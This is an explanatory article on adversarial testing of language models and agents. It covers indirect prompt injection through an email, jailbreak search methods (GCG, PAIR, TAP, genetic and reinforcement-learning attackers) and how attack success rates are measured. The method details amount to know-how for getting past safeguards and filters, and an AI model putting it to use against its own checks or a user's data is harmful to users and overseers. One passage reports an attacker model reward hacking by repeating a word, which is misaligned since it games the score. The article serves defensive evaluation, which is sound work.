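# Adversarial testing during model development: measuring how easily manipulated inputs change what an AI model does

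## Manipulated inputs and who is assumed to attack

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI model on purpose to find out how easily someone could make it misbehave. Developers test their own models this way during training and evaluation, and use the results to choose defences and train later versions. Much of the current work concerns large language models and the agents built on them. An agent uses a language model to read emails, files or web pages and call software tools on a user's behalf.

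In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain how Google DeepMind tests Gemini, Google's model, using the example of a user who asks it to summarise the unread emails in an inbox. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to the attacker's address. Gemini calls a function that fetches the emails, including the attacker's. If the attack works, the model then calls a second function that sends out the private messages. The user has done nothing unusual, and the attacker has not accessed the user's account. In the simulated conversations used for testing, the private data are passport numbers, social security numbers and password reset tokens.

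### Why an instruction in an email can work

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, fetched emails and its own earlier output as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers tag each part with its source, such as the user or a tool, but the tags are enforced only by training the model to give tool output no authority.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which fixes the command before the visitor's text arrives. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against expecting the same fix for language models. The article explains that a model only predicts the next token and has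 no separate categories for data and instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to grammar, because a parser can tell code from data in SQL but has no comparable way to do so in natural language.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. In all four models tested, the probes still gave the text a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output, which shows that the text's style affected the result more than its tag did. The probe scores also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers put one fixed data-theft command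 into 212 different framings and ran 1,000 attempts on an agent. The success rate rose from 2% where the probes scored the command least user-like to 70% where they scored it most user-like. A separate attack imitated the model's own reasoning, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers reworded the text to keep the argument but remove the style. The four models are mid-sized, at 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

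Whether the fault is permanent depends on the architecture. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that maps instructions and data into one shared space with no enforced separation. The proof does not cover models that enforce separation. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) compares two versions of each of two small open models, trained on the same data. One version had the usual single stream, and the other had separate streams for system instructions, user input and the model's response. The separate-stream versions resisted injections better without any security training. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that the single stream is a design choice.

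### Jailbreaks and injections

An adversarial input is one that someone writes or alters to make the model behave in a way its developer or user does not intend. In a direct prompt injection, the person using the model supplies the manipulative text. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making explosives. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in third-party content that the model reads while working for someone else. The forwarded emails are one example. David C gives another, in which a job applicant uses hidden text in a CV to tell the recruiter's screening model to approve the application.

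Terms for attacks by users vary a little. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls any attack by the main user a "direct prompting attack". It reserves "direct prompt injection" for attacks in which the user's text is added after more trusted instructions, such as those from the application's designer.

Refusing is enough against a jailbreak, because the request itself is harmful. An injection is harder to handle, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PIPETTE*, because the user's request is legitimate and the material the agent needs is right next to the attacker's text. An agent that halts at the first suspicious sentence protects the private data but leaves the user without a summary, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the user's work has succeeded. The agent has to ignore the injected instruction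 and use the rest of the email to finish the job.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal. ASR isn't enough on its own, because an agent that refuses everything would have a perfect ASR of zero but complete no tasks. He and colleagues report it together with utility under attack, the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still completes the user's task, and benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks it completes when nobody is attacking.

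### The threat model

An ASR means little without a threat model, which states who is assumed to be attacking. The threat model has four parts: the attacker's goal, what they can change (control), what they can see or already know (knowledge), and what resources they can use (budget).

Shi and colleagues write theirs out in full. The goal is a specific function call that sends private data to the attacker. The attacker controls an email or a calendar entry that the agent may fetch, and cannot edit the user's request. The attacker may guess what the user will ask, but does not know the private data in advance. In slightly simplified notation, the ideal attack text is

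$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(M(u,d,x),\,d)\big]$$

where *u* is the user's side of the conversation, *d* the private data, *x* the attacker's text, and *M* the model's output when it receives all three together. *A* equals 1 if that output contains the right function call with the right data in it, and 0 otherwise. The attacker has to settle on *x* before knowing *u* or *d*, so the formula rewards a text that works on average across many people's conversations.

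Shi et al. let the attacker query the model many times while preparing, without rate limits or monitoring, and then submit only the best text. He et al. give the attacker a larger budget, letting it keep querying the deployed agent on each separate task and rewrite the text every time. ASRs from the two set-ups are not comparable, even for the same model.

Knowledge comes in three conventional levels of access:

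- **White-box:** the attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture and the trained weights.
- **Grey-box:** the attacker has something in between. For language models this often means the model's output probabilities, or a way to estimate them.
- **Black-box:** the attacker can send inputs and read the final outputs, and has little or no other information.

The probabilities in the grey-box case are very useful to an attacker because they show whether the last change of wording made the function call more likely. When a black-box attempt fails, the attacker often learns only that the call did not happen.

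Outsiders usually have only black-box access to a commercial model. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give the two standard reasons for testing against stronger attackers anyway. White-box access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate estimate of robustness. And under Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography, a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. White-box testing is harder with agents because many white-box attacks follow gradients, which show what small change to the input would most help the attack, and gradients cannot be computed through a call to an outside tool. A study by He and colleagues therefore assumes an attacker who knows the agent's architecture and its defence, but tests only with attacks that need no gradients.

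Changing the assumed attacker can change what a test measures, even when the model stays the same. If a developer assumes that the attacker is the user and the goal is racist text, the test measures how well the model recognises and refuses forbidden content, and a model that always refuses has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. If the attacker is instead the sender of an email and the goal is a forwarded message, the test measures whether the model keeps track of whose instruction it is following. Forwarding a message is an ordinary task that breaks no content rule. Shi and colleagues observe that even a "perfectly safe" model could carry out the injected instruction, because nothing about it looks illegitimate. A perfect result on the first test therefore doesn't show how the model would do on the second.

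### Average cases and worst cases

Shi and colleagues use batteries to distinguish safety from security. Safety concerns how often batteries fail in normal use, while security concerns how easily someone can deliberately make one fail remotely. Ordinary reliability figures average over the inputs that happen to turn up, but an attacker chooses the input. A model that ignored stray instructions in 999 out of 1,000 emails would have a good average, but an attacker who found the one that worked could send it to everyone.

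Schwinn and colleagues define robustness as a worst case:

$$\delta^{*}(x) = \max_{\tilde{x}\,\in\,C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* an ordinary input, *C(x)* the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows, and *d*<sub>out</sub> a measure of how far the output moves. Computing this maximum exactly is infeasible for most practical models. A known attack gives a lower bound on it. An upper bound needs a mathematical guarantee, and according to Shi and colleagues, such guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of security, because the tester may not have searched well enough.

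The email objective above combines the two ideas by taking the worst case over the attacker's text and averaging over users and their data, which the attacker doesn't control.

### Static and adaptive attacks

How hard the tester searches depends partly on whether the attack can change. A static attack is fixed in advance and reused regardless of the model or defence under test, like one stock injection pasted into every test email. A defence-adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to pass. For example, if the developer has added a filter for suspicious emails, the attacker writes a text meant to get through it. In an iterative-adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly sends a version, watches how the target responds and revises the attack accordingly. An attack can be both defence-adaptive and iterative-adaptive.

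The literature uses "adaptive" for two kinds of attacker, a double meaning that He and colleagues trace to two research communities. Machine-learning researchers have mostly meant an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers have mostly meant one who refines the attack by interacting with the target. A claim that a defence "withstands adaptive attacks" could mean either, and the difference matters because defences that withstand static attacks often fail against adaptive ones.

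### From images to text

Researchers studied inputs that fool classifiers long before language models existed. Vassilev and colleagues date the early work to 1988, with attacks on spam filters following in 2004. The modern field starts in 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find such inputs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that a change too small for a person to notice could change an image classifier's answer, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different pictures. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) got malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Their stated aim, which is close to today's practice, was to show designers how a classifier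 performs under attack so that they could choose a better one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, and that nobody had yet built a model that resisted such changes at full accuracy on normal images. Training on the altered images (adversarial training) became one of the main defences. The problem has persisted through a decade of work, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with a picture of a panda that a network mislabels after an invisible change.

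Attacks on image classifiers were clearly defined. A typical rule let the attacker shift each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. Some such limit was necessary, since swapping a cat photo for a dog photo is not an attack. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe how attacks on language models lack both a clear limit and a clear test of success. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, and because the forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the question was, there is no natural limit on how far the attacker may depart from an ordinary prompt. There is also no agreed measure of harm, so two careful people can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. The paper reports some researchers' view that stopping a jailbreak might be simpler, because the model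 only has to avoid certain outputs and need not label every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes "never produces this" hard even to define. The success of an injection is easier to judge, because a tester can check whether the email was sent, but the attacker's text is just as unbounded.

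## How attacks are searched for

Much of the work in adversarial testing is searching for attacks that succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most search methods as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by running them against the target, selects the most promising, and updates the way it generates candidates before the next round. The candidates may come from a person, a rule that swaps tokens at random, or another language model. When software does the searching, testers call it automated red-teaming.

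### What the search tries to maximise

The email objective averages an attack's success over users and private data that the attacker cannot see, so nobody can compute it exactly. Shi and colleagues approximate it with invented conversations:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[A(M(u_i,d_i,x),\,d_i)=0\big]$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* and *d<sub>i</sub>* are the user's side and the private data in the *i*-th invented conversation. The sum gives the share of the *N* conversations in which the attack fails. An attacker who can see output probabilities can replace that share with the average of −log *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model makes the function call the attacker wants in conversation *i*.

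For each scenario, the Gemini team wrote 2,000 prompts, each with its own conversation and secret, and split them into training, validation and test sets. Each step of the search scores a candidate on a random batch of 25 to 50 training conversations, while the reported ASR comes from 500 test conversations. Without this separation, the search could produce wording that exploits quirks of the training conversations and fails on others.

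The team's simplest attack starts with one blunt instruction, randomly drops vowels and changes capitals, and keeps the best version so far. Over 100 steps, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 8% to 44% on the training conversations, but only from 4% to 32% on the validation set. In the main experiments, the team reports whichever text scored highest on the test set, which slightly favours the attacker. This can overstate how well an attack works, but for a developer worried about missing attacks, that is better than understating it.

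A jailbreaker usually has an easier problem than the sender of a malicious email. The jailbreaker knows their own request and can keep querying until some text works on it once, while the sender needs one text that works on strangers' AI systems. This difference alone can change the number of queries needed by a factor of a hundred.

### What a score has to provide

Suppose an attacker tries ten candidates and all of them fail. If the score is only yes or no, all ten get zero, and the attacker has no basis for choosing which to build on in the second round. Nasr and colleagues point out that this turns the loop into random search. Averaging over a batch of conversations gives fractions instead of zeros and ones, but only once a candidate succeeds in some of them.

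For jailbreaks, a judge model can grade answers and give a half-useful one a middling score. Shi and colleagues found that this didn't help with injections, because the model either sent the passport number or didn't. They instead used edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn the model's output into the function call the attacker wants. A call to the right function with the number missing is much closer to that target than an ordinary email summary, so the search keeps the text that produced it and refines it.

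Output probabilities give an even finer signal, because they can change while the visible output stays the same. How useful they are depends on the target. In a jailbreak, the probability that the answer opens with an agreeing word often predicts the rest of the answer well. A function call, however, has to be correct to the end. The Gemini team's probability score compared the average log-probability of the malicious call with that of a refusal, and it guided the search badly. With averaging, many likely tokens could outweigh one very unlikely token at the start, such as the marker that begins a tool call. Summing the log-probabilities would have favoured short outputs. The score also fell when the model changed a quotation mark or a space, even if the call would still have worked. In the vowel-dropping experiment, the score had little correlation with success.

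Nasr's team also found log-probability unhelpful for injections. They gave their proposer the target's written response and a 1-to-10 score from a separate critic model.

### Searching token by token

The best-known search that uses gradients is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023. It looks for a short string of tokens, usually added to the end of a prompt, that makes the model produce a chosen output. *Claudini* (2026), a study of such algorithms, gives the loss they minimise:

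$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\big(t_i \mid c(x),\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\big)$$

The chosen output is *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>T</sub>*, and *c(x)* is the whole input, including the attacker's string *x*. For every position in the string, the algorithm uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss. It then tries a batch of promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

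GCG needs white-box access and a lot of computation. According to Nasr and colleagues, a standard run takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a 20-token string. GCG stalls because gradients describe tiny continuous changes, while tokens can only be replaced whole, and a small change of wording can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on ordinary text.

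Some of that weakness may come from the particular algorithms. *Claudini* gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attacks and a fixed compute budget, and had them write and test new versions in a loop. One target was a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best published method got 47.5% of 40 held-out harmful queries past it, and the best agent-written one got 80%. The published methods had overfitted, reaching a lower loss than the agent-written ones on the single query used for development but a much higher loss on the held-out queries. Most of the agents' progress came from recombining and retuning old methods. When one agent started with only GCG, its best loss on a related task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the library.

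*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes a random search that needs grey-box access but no gradients. The method adds 25 tokens to a hand-written template, changes a few neighbouring tokens at random, and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeing word. It runs for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to 10 restarts. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 harmful requests, random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search from a string that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. The paper tested models that are now older, and the search cannot run where the provider doesn't return probabilities.

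Shi and colleagues' beam search for injections is similar, but it keeps several candidates (the beam) at once. It starts from a plain request to send the private data, appends random tokens, and keeps them if they raise the probability of the function call the attacker wants. In early tests it was more efficient than GCG at producing attacks that carried over to new conversations, so the team dropped GCG.

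### Language models as proposers

A language model can search for attacks by rewriting the whole prompt in ordinary prose. In PAIR, one of the first methods of this kind, an attacker model reads the target's reply and a judge's score, then revises the prompt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) explores several branches of rewrites at once, and a critic model discards the weak ones and suggests improvements to the rest. Both methods need only black-box access to the target. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 35.3 model calls per successful jailbreak for PAIR and 26.4 for TAP, including calls to the attacker model.

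The Gemini team adapted TAP to injections, using edit distance as the score. They also built an actor-critic attack, in which one model proposes texts and another suggests changes based on the target's output probabilities. They ran the adapted TAP, the actor-critic attack and beam search against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in twelve settings that varied the private data, the tool and the format of the attacker's text. The medians below are calculated from their results.

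| Search | Access | Signal | Median ASR | Median queries (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Black-box | Edit distance | 96% | 3,240 (1,080–4,860) |
| Actor-critic | Grey-box | Output probability | 52% | 5,265 (270–23,760) |
| Beam search | Grey-box | Output probability | 81% | 31,298 (12,519–250,375) |

TAP had the highest ASR in ten of the twelve settings despite having the least access, which fits the team's criticism of probability scores. The methods also propose texts differently, so the difference in signal may not explain the whole gap. TAP's one conspicuous failure was extracting a long password reset token through an email in a structured format, where its ASR was 12% and beam search's was 86%. A developer who had run only TAP would have thought that setting fairly safe. The team put the cost of a highly successful attack text at under $10.

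A judge that gives more detailed feedback can make each query more useful. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by multiplying the probability that it engages with the harmful request by a measure of how specific it is, so an answer that agrees but contains nothing concrete scores low. The attacker model also receives scores for relevance and completeness, and when an attempt improves, the next one targets whichever of specificity and completeness is weaker. With 10 queries per request, the method averaged 84.4% on a standard set of harmful requests across five small open models, compared with 72.6% for TAP and 58.8% for PAIR. The method also switches strategies and restarts stuck attempts from the best one found so far, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's contribution. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer commercial model, it reached only 19%,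 and TAP reached 15%.

Genetic search keeps a population of attacks and uses them to create new ones. Nasr and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites, which sorts attacks into a grid by length and diversity and keeps only the best in each cell. This stops one successful style from crowding out the others. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a sample of past attempts with their scores and the target's responses, then writes eight new candidates. The attacker needs only black-box access.

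The researchers tested it on simulated agent tasks, with a limit of 800 queries per task. It broke every task on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries to the first success. On GPT-5 Mini it broke 75% of tasks, with a median of 58 queries among those it broke. Both medians are far below the Gemini team's thousands of queries, but each attack here had to work on only one task. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers expect several parallel runs to gain more than one longer run. They noticed no strategy completely new to the literature.

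### People

A person can run the same loop by typing into a text box. In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, Nasr's team had more than 500 participants write injections for the same kind of agent tasks. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which many black-box attackers can't, but they didn't know which defences were in place. Shorter successful injections earned more points, so people kept revising ones that already worked.

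At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 tasks that both people and the genetic search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. That comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people tried a task independently and the search had one attempt. Of the three participants who tried all 29 tasks, the best broke 75% and the other two scored below the search. Human testing is also limited by cost and by variation in skill and effort. The Gemini team found its first successful injections by hand, but soon couldn't keep up with new model versions that way.

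### More attempts or better attempts

An attacker with a fixed number of queries can spend them on independent attempts or on refining one line of attack. The independent approach, best-of-N, makes random variations of a text until one works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

When *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5%, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds 64% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a similar increase in practice, with repeated sampling raising a disguised request's success rate from 4.7% on a single try to 67%. But this calculation overestimates success when some requests are much harder than others. If half of them have a 10% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but twenty attempts succeed on only 44% of requests. Best-of-N fails on requests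 where no random variation works, because it doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, compared best-of-N with an extended version of PAIR, which refines its prompts using the target's replies. They tested both on 60 harmful requests and eight targets, with a budget of 512 target responses per request. PAIR had the higher success rate on six targets, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it succeeded on 83% of requests and best-of-N on 50%. The two tied at 5% on another target. On Llama 3 8B, best-of-N succeeded on 73% of requests and PAIR on 33%, and the gap was similar on 40 further requests. Refinement can only help if the target's replies contain some hint about what to change, and a flat refusal may contain none. A tester who used only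 one of the two methods would have badly underestimated how vulnerable at least one of these models was.

Attacks that make the same number of queries can still use different amounts of compute. PAIR also runs an attacker model to write each attempt, while best-of-N needs only a few lines of code. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) raises the same objection to comparing a 500-step GCG run with a method that rewrites the prompt once, and proposes discounting an attack's success by the number of steps it took.

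### Training the attacker

The methods so far keep the attacker model's weights fixed, while reinforcement learning updates them. The attacker model writes texts, receives a reward for how well each one worked, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The goal is then to find a model that is good at generating attacks, rather than a single effective text.

Black-box access is enough in principle, although for several defences Nasr and colleagues based the reward partly on the target's output probabilities. Their attacker had 32 sessions for each test case and five tries per session, and it saw the response and score after each try. Against one defence it scored almost nothing at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. If the attacker never finds a partial success, it has no reward to learn from. The other common failure is reward hacking,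 in which the attacker raises its score without achieving the real goal. When one reward measured how likely the target was to output a certain word, the attacker learned to repeat the word many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text.

Training an attacker is expensive, so it is most useful if it also works on goals it hasn't seen. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). A larger model turned each goal, written in plain English, into specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a checklist for judging success. The attacker trained on about 36,000 prompts built from this material. It received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a well-formed attack that failed and −0.2 for output that contained no readable attack. Scoring well-formed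 failures above unreadable output taught the attacker the format before it had learned to make attacks that succeeded.

On the kinds of goals it was trained on, the attacker reached an ASR of 85%, while the untrained Qwen3-8B reached 33.89% from the same detailed prompts. On new goals, the trained attacker reached 29.35% and the untrained model 20.87%. Training therefore multiplied success by about 2.5 on familiar goals and 1.4 on new ones. The trained attacker's two ASRs aren't directly comparable, because a language model used the checklists to judge attacks on familiar goals, while fixed pattern-matching programs judged attacks on new ones. Some new goals also scored zero for every attacker because the larger model had changed their meaning when it wrote the prompts. It is safer to compare the gains over the untrained model, and by that measure most of the improvement still didn't carry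 over to new goals.

Overfitting seems to be part of the reason. Padmakumar and colleagues chose their main version of the attacker by its performance on familiar goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. For some new goals, success peaked early in training and then declined, while it kept rising on the familiar ones.

Limbach and colleagues offer a trained attacker as a standard test for jailbreaks. Image-classifier research has had one since AutoAttack, a fixed procedure that made published defences easier to compare. They set six requirements for a language-model equivalent: it should need only black-box access, transfer to other models and requests, adjust to the defence in front of it, take little manual work, be cheap to run, and produce answers that are actually harmful. Their method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains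 a generator *G* with parameters θ to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G_{\theta}(\cdot\mid b),\; y\sim M(x)}\big[h(b,y)\big]$$

where *B* is a set of harmful requests, *x* an attack written for request *b*, *y* the target's answer, and *h* a judge's harm score between 0 and 1. The generator is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right, and its attacks are 32 tokens long. In each cycle it writes attacks, the judge scores the answers, and the researchers pair attacks that scored high with attacks that scored low. Training then makes the better one of each pair more likely, and the improved generator starts the next cycle. No gradient has to pass through the target, so the method also works on a commercial model with a hidden filter.

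On 40 requests kept out of training, IHO beat every other attack on all eight targets, with ASRs from 45% to 97%. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed filter, a generator trained on an open Qwen model reached 92.5% in 128 attempts per request, while the two comparison attacks stayed below 28%. This was an easier test than the one on which the NVIDIA attacker appeared to generalise far less well. The 40 requests came from the same benchmark and harm categories as the training requests, whereas NVIDIA held out whole kinds of goal.

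IHO still falls short of a fixed standard because a tester may have to train a new generator for each defence. A generator trained on a weak model does poorly against a much stronger one, and vice versa. The generator also learns from a judge that makes mistakes. One of the researchers labelled a sample of answers without knowing which attack had produced them, and these labels showed that the automated scores overstated ASR by up to 213%. IHO still outperformed the comparison attacks after correction.

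## Turning attack results into a robustness score

A search for attacks produces a record of attempts, some of which worked. To compare two models, or one model before and after a defence is added, the developer has to reduce that record to a few numbers. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same models differently.

### From changed outputs to counted successes

The most general measure of robustness is how far an attacker can move a model's output, the worst-case distance δ* defined earlier. For an image classifier, the distance can be very simple: 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes. This leads to robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every alteration the rules allow:

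$$\text{RA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\tilde{x}\,\in\,C(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde{x})=y_i\big]$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct label of image *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *C(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the set of allowed alterations. Testers can't try every alteration, so they run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on the true score, and a better attack can only lower that limit.

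A certified radius is a distance within which it is proven that no change to the input can alter the label. Suppose the classifier's score for the right label exceeds the next-highest score by a margin *m*, and the margin can shrink by at most *L* for each unit of change in the image. Any change that alters the label must then be at least *m/L* in size. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2024) average guaranteed distances over images from a generative model to get one figure for the whole classifier. When they ran a well-known attack on small photographs, it never succeeded with a change smaller than the guaranteed distance, as one would expect if the guarantee is sound.

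A language model's output is harder to compare, because the model assigns probabilities to an enormous number of possible replies. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, measures how much these probabilities shift at each step of the reply when someone slightly alters the input. One suitable measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,W)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,W)$$

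where *P* and *Q* are the next-token probabilities before and after the change, *W* is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

A large divergence doesn't always matter, though. Two refusals worded differently can be far apart, while a reply that leaks a passport number may differ from a safe one by a few tokens. Schwinn and colleagues note generally that the usual distances between outputs don't capture meaning, so a person or another model has to judge what happened.

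Maloyan also proves a bound on vulnerability for rules that give a discrete verdict, such as accept or reject. Let *R*<sub>class</sub>(*h*) be the probability that the verdict of a rule *h* stays the same after a small change to the input. If the attack makes only small, local changes, the vulnerability *V(h)* is at most 1 − *R*<sub>class</sub>(*h*). The proof doesn't cover most jailbreaks and injections, because they can be any length. For attacks outside the proof, the thesis relies on a model fitted to data.

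Certificates do exist for some narrower properties of language models. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) limits the probability that a model produces text outside its intended subject, even under attack. That could help with a customer-service bot that should only discuss tax returns, but not with the malicious email in the inbox, because forwarding messages is part of an email assistant's intended subject.

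Most tests of language models therefore count successes and report an ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. They liken careless use of ASRs to a drug trial that compares the three-year survival rate under one treatment with the two-year rate under another, which would be invalid even if both rates were accurate.

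Counting successes also discards information about near misses. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) fix the first token of a reply, sample many continuations from it, and repeat this for other first tokens. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with agreement 1% of the time, and 90% of the replies that open with agreement are harmful. The risk from agreement is 0.9% per reply, but a tester who looks only at the most likely reply sees a refusal and records zero. Zhou and Wang found risky openings of this kind in several models, even when the output appeared safe. The method needs many more samples per prompt than a single yes-or-no test.

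### Three kinds of success rate

Suppose a tester makes *k* attempts in each of *n* scenarios, where a scenario is one harmful request or one user task. Let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if attempt *j* succeeds in scenario *i*, and 0 otherwise. The same record gives three different rates:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any of }k}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{j}s_{ij}\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{best single}}=\max_{j}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}s_{ij}$$

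The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that work. The any-of-*k* rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. The best-single rate is the success rate of the most effective text, and it applies when attempt *j* uses the same text in every scenario.

Three imaginary models show how far apart the rates can be. All of them have a per-attempt ASR of 1%.

| How the successes are spread | Per attempt | Any of 100 | Best single text |
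|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1% chance | 1% | 63% | about 1% |
| One scenario in ten has a 10% chance per attempt, the rest have none | 1% | 10% | about 1% |
| One text in a hundred works everywhere, the rest never work | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. In the second row, at least one of 100 attempts almost always succeeds in the vulnerable tenth of scenarios and none succeeds elsewhere, so the attack works in about 10% of scenarios. The last column assumes that the tester measures the chosen text on fresh scenarios. Its success rate on the original ones would be inflated, because the best result out of a hundred texts is partly luck.

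These models also call for different responses. Limiting the number of attempts would help the first model a lot but do little for the second, whose developer should find out what the vulnerable scenarios have in common. The third is the most dangerous for an email assistant, since an attacker can send the one text that works to everybody.

The right success rate to use depends on the attacker. For someone sending a malicious email, it is the success rate of the best single text. For a jailbreaker who keeps trying on one request, it is the any-of-*k* rate. The formula for independent attempts doesn't apply to a search that learns from its failures, such as the genetic search by Nasr's team.

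Chouldechova and colleagues show the second row's effect in a real model. They sampled replies to 100 harmful requests at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the replies are. The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual requests became much more varied as the temperature rose. A tester who reported only the average would have missed this change, which affects how many requests eventually succeed when they are repeated.

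Variation in the chance of success across scenarios also affects how quickly the overall success rate grows with repeated attempts. If every scenario has the same chance, the share that survives shrinks exponentially. If the chances vary and many are close to zero, the share shrinks much more slowly. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found slow polynomial growth in success when they only sampled repeatedly and exponential growth when they added an adversarial prompt injection. Extrapolating from ten attempts to a thousand is therefore unwise without knowing which kind of growth applies.

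Filters have the same problem. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) tests language models that screen inputs for attacks, using instructions written by three automatic methods. With up to 40 tries per attack, filters from one method let at least one try through in 80% of cases, and filters from another reached 80% at 100 tries. Filters from the paper's own method, which limits the share of missed attacks during optimisation, stayed at or below 7% through 100 tries. But the method's mathematical guarantee covers only single queries, so the 7% is an experimental result about one way of varying the attack.

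### What the attacker spends

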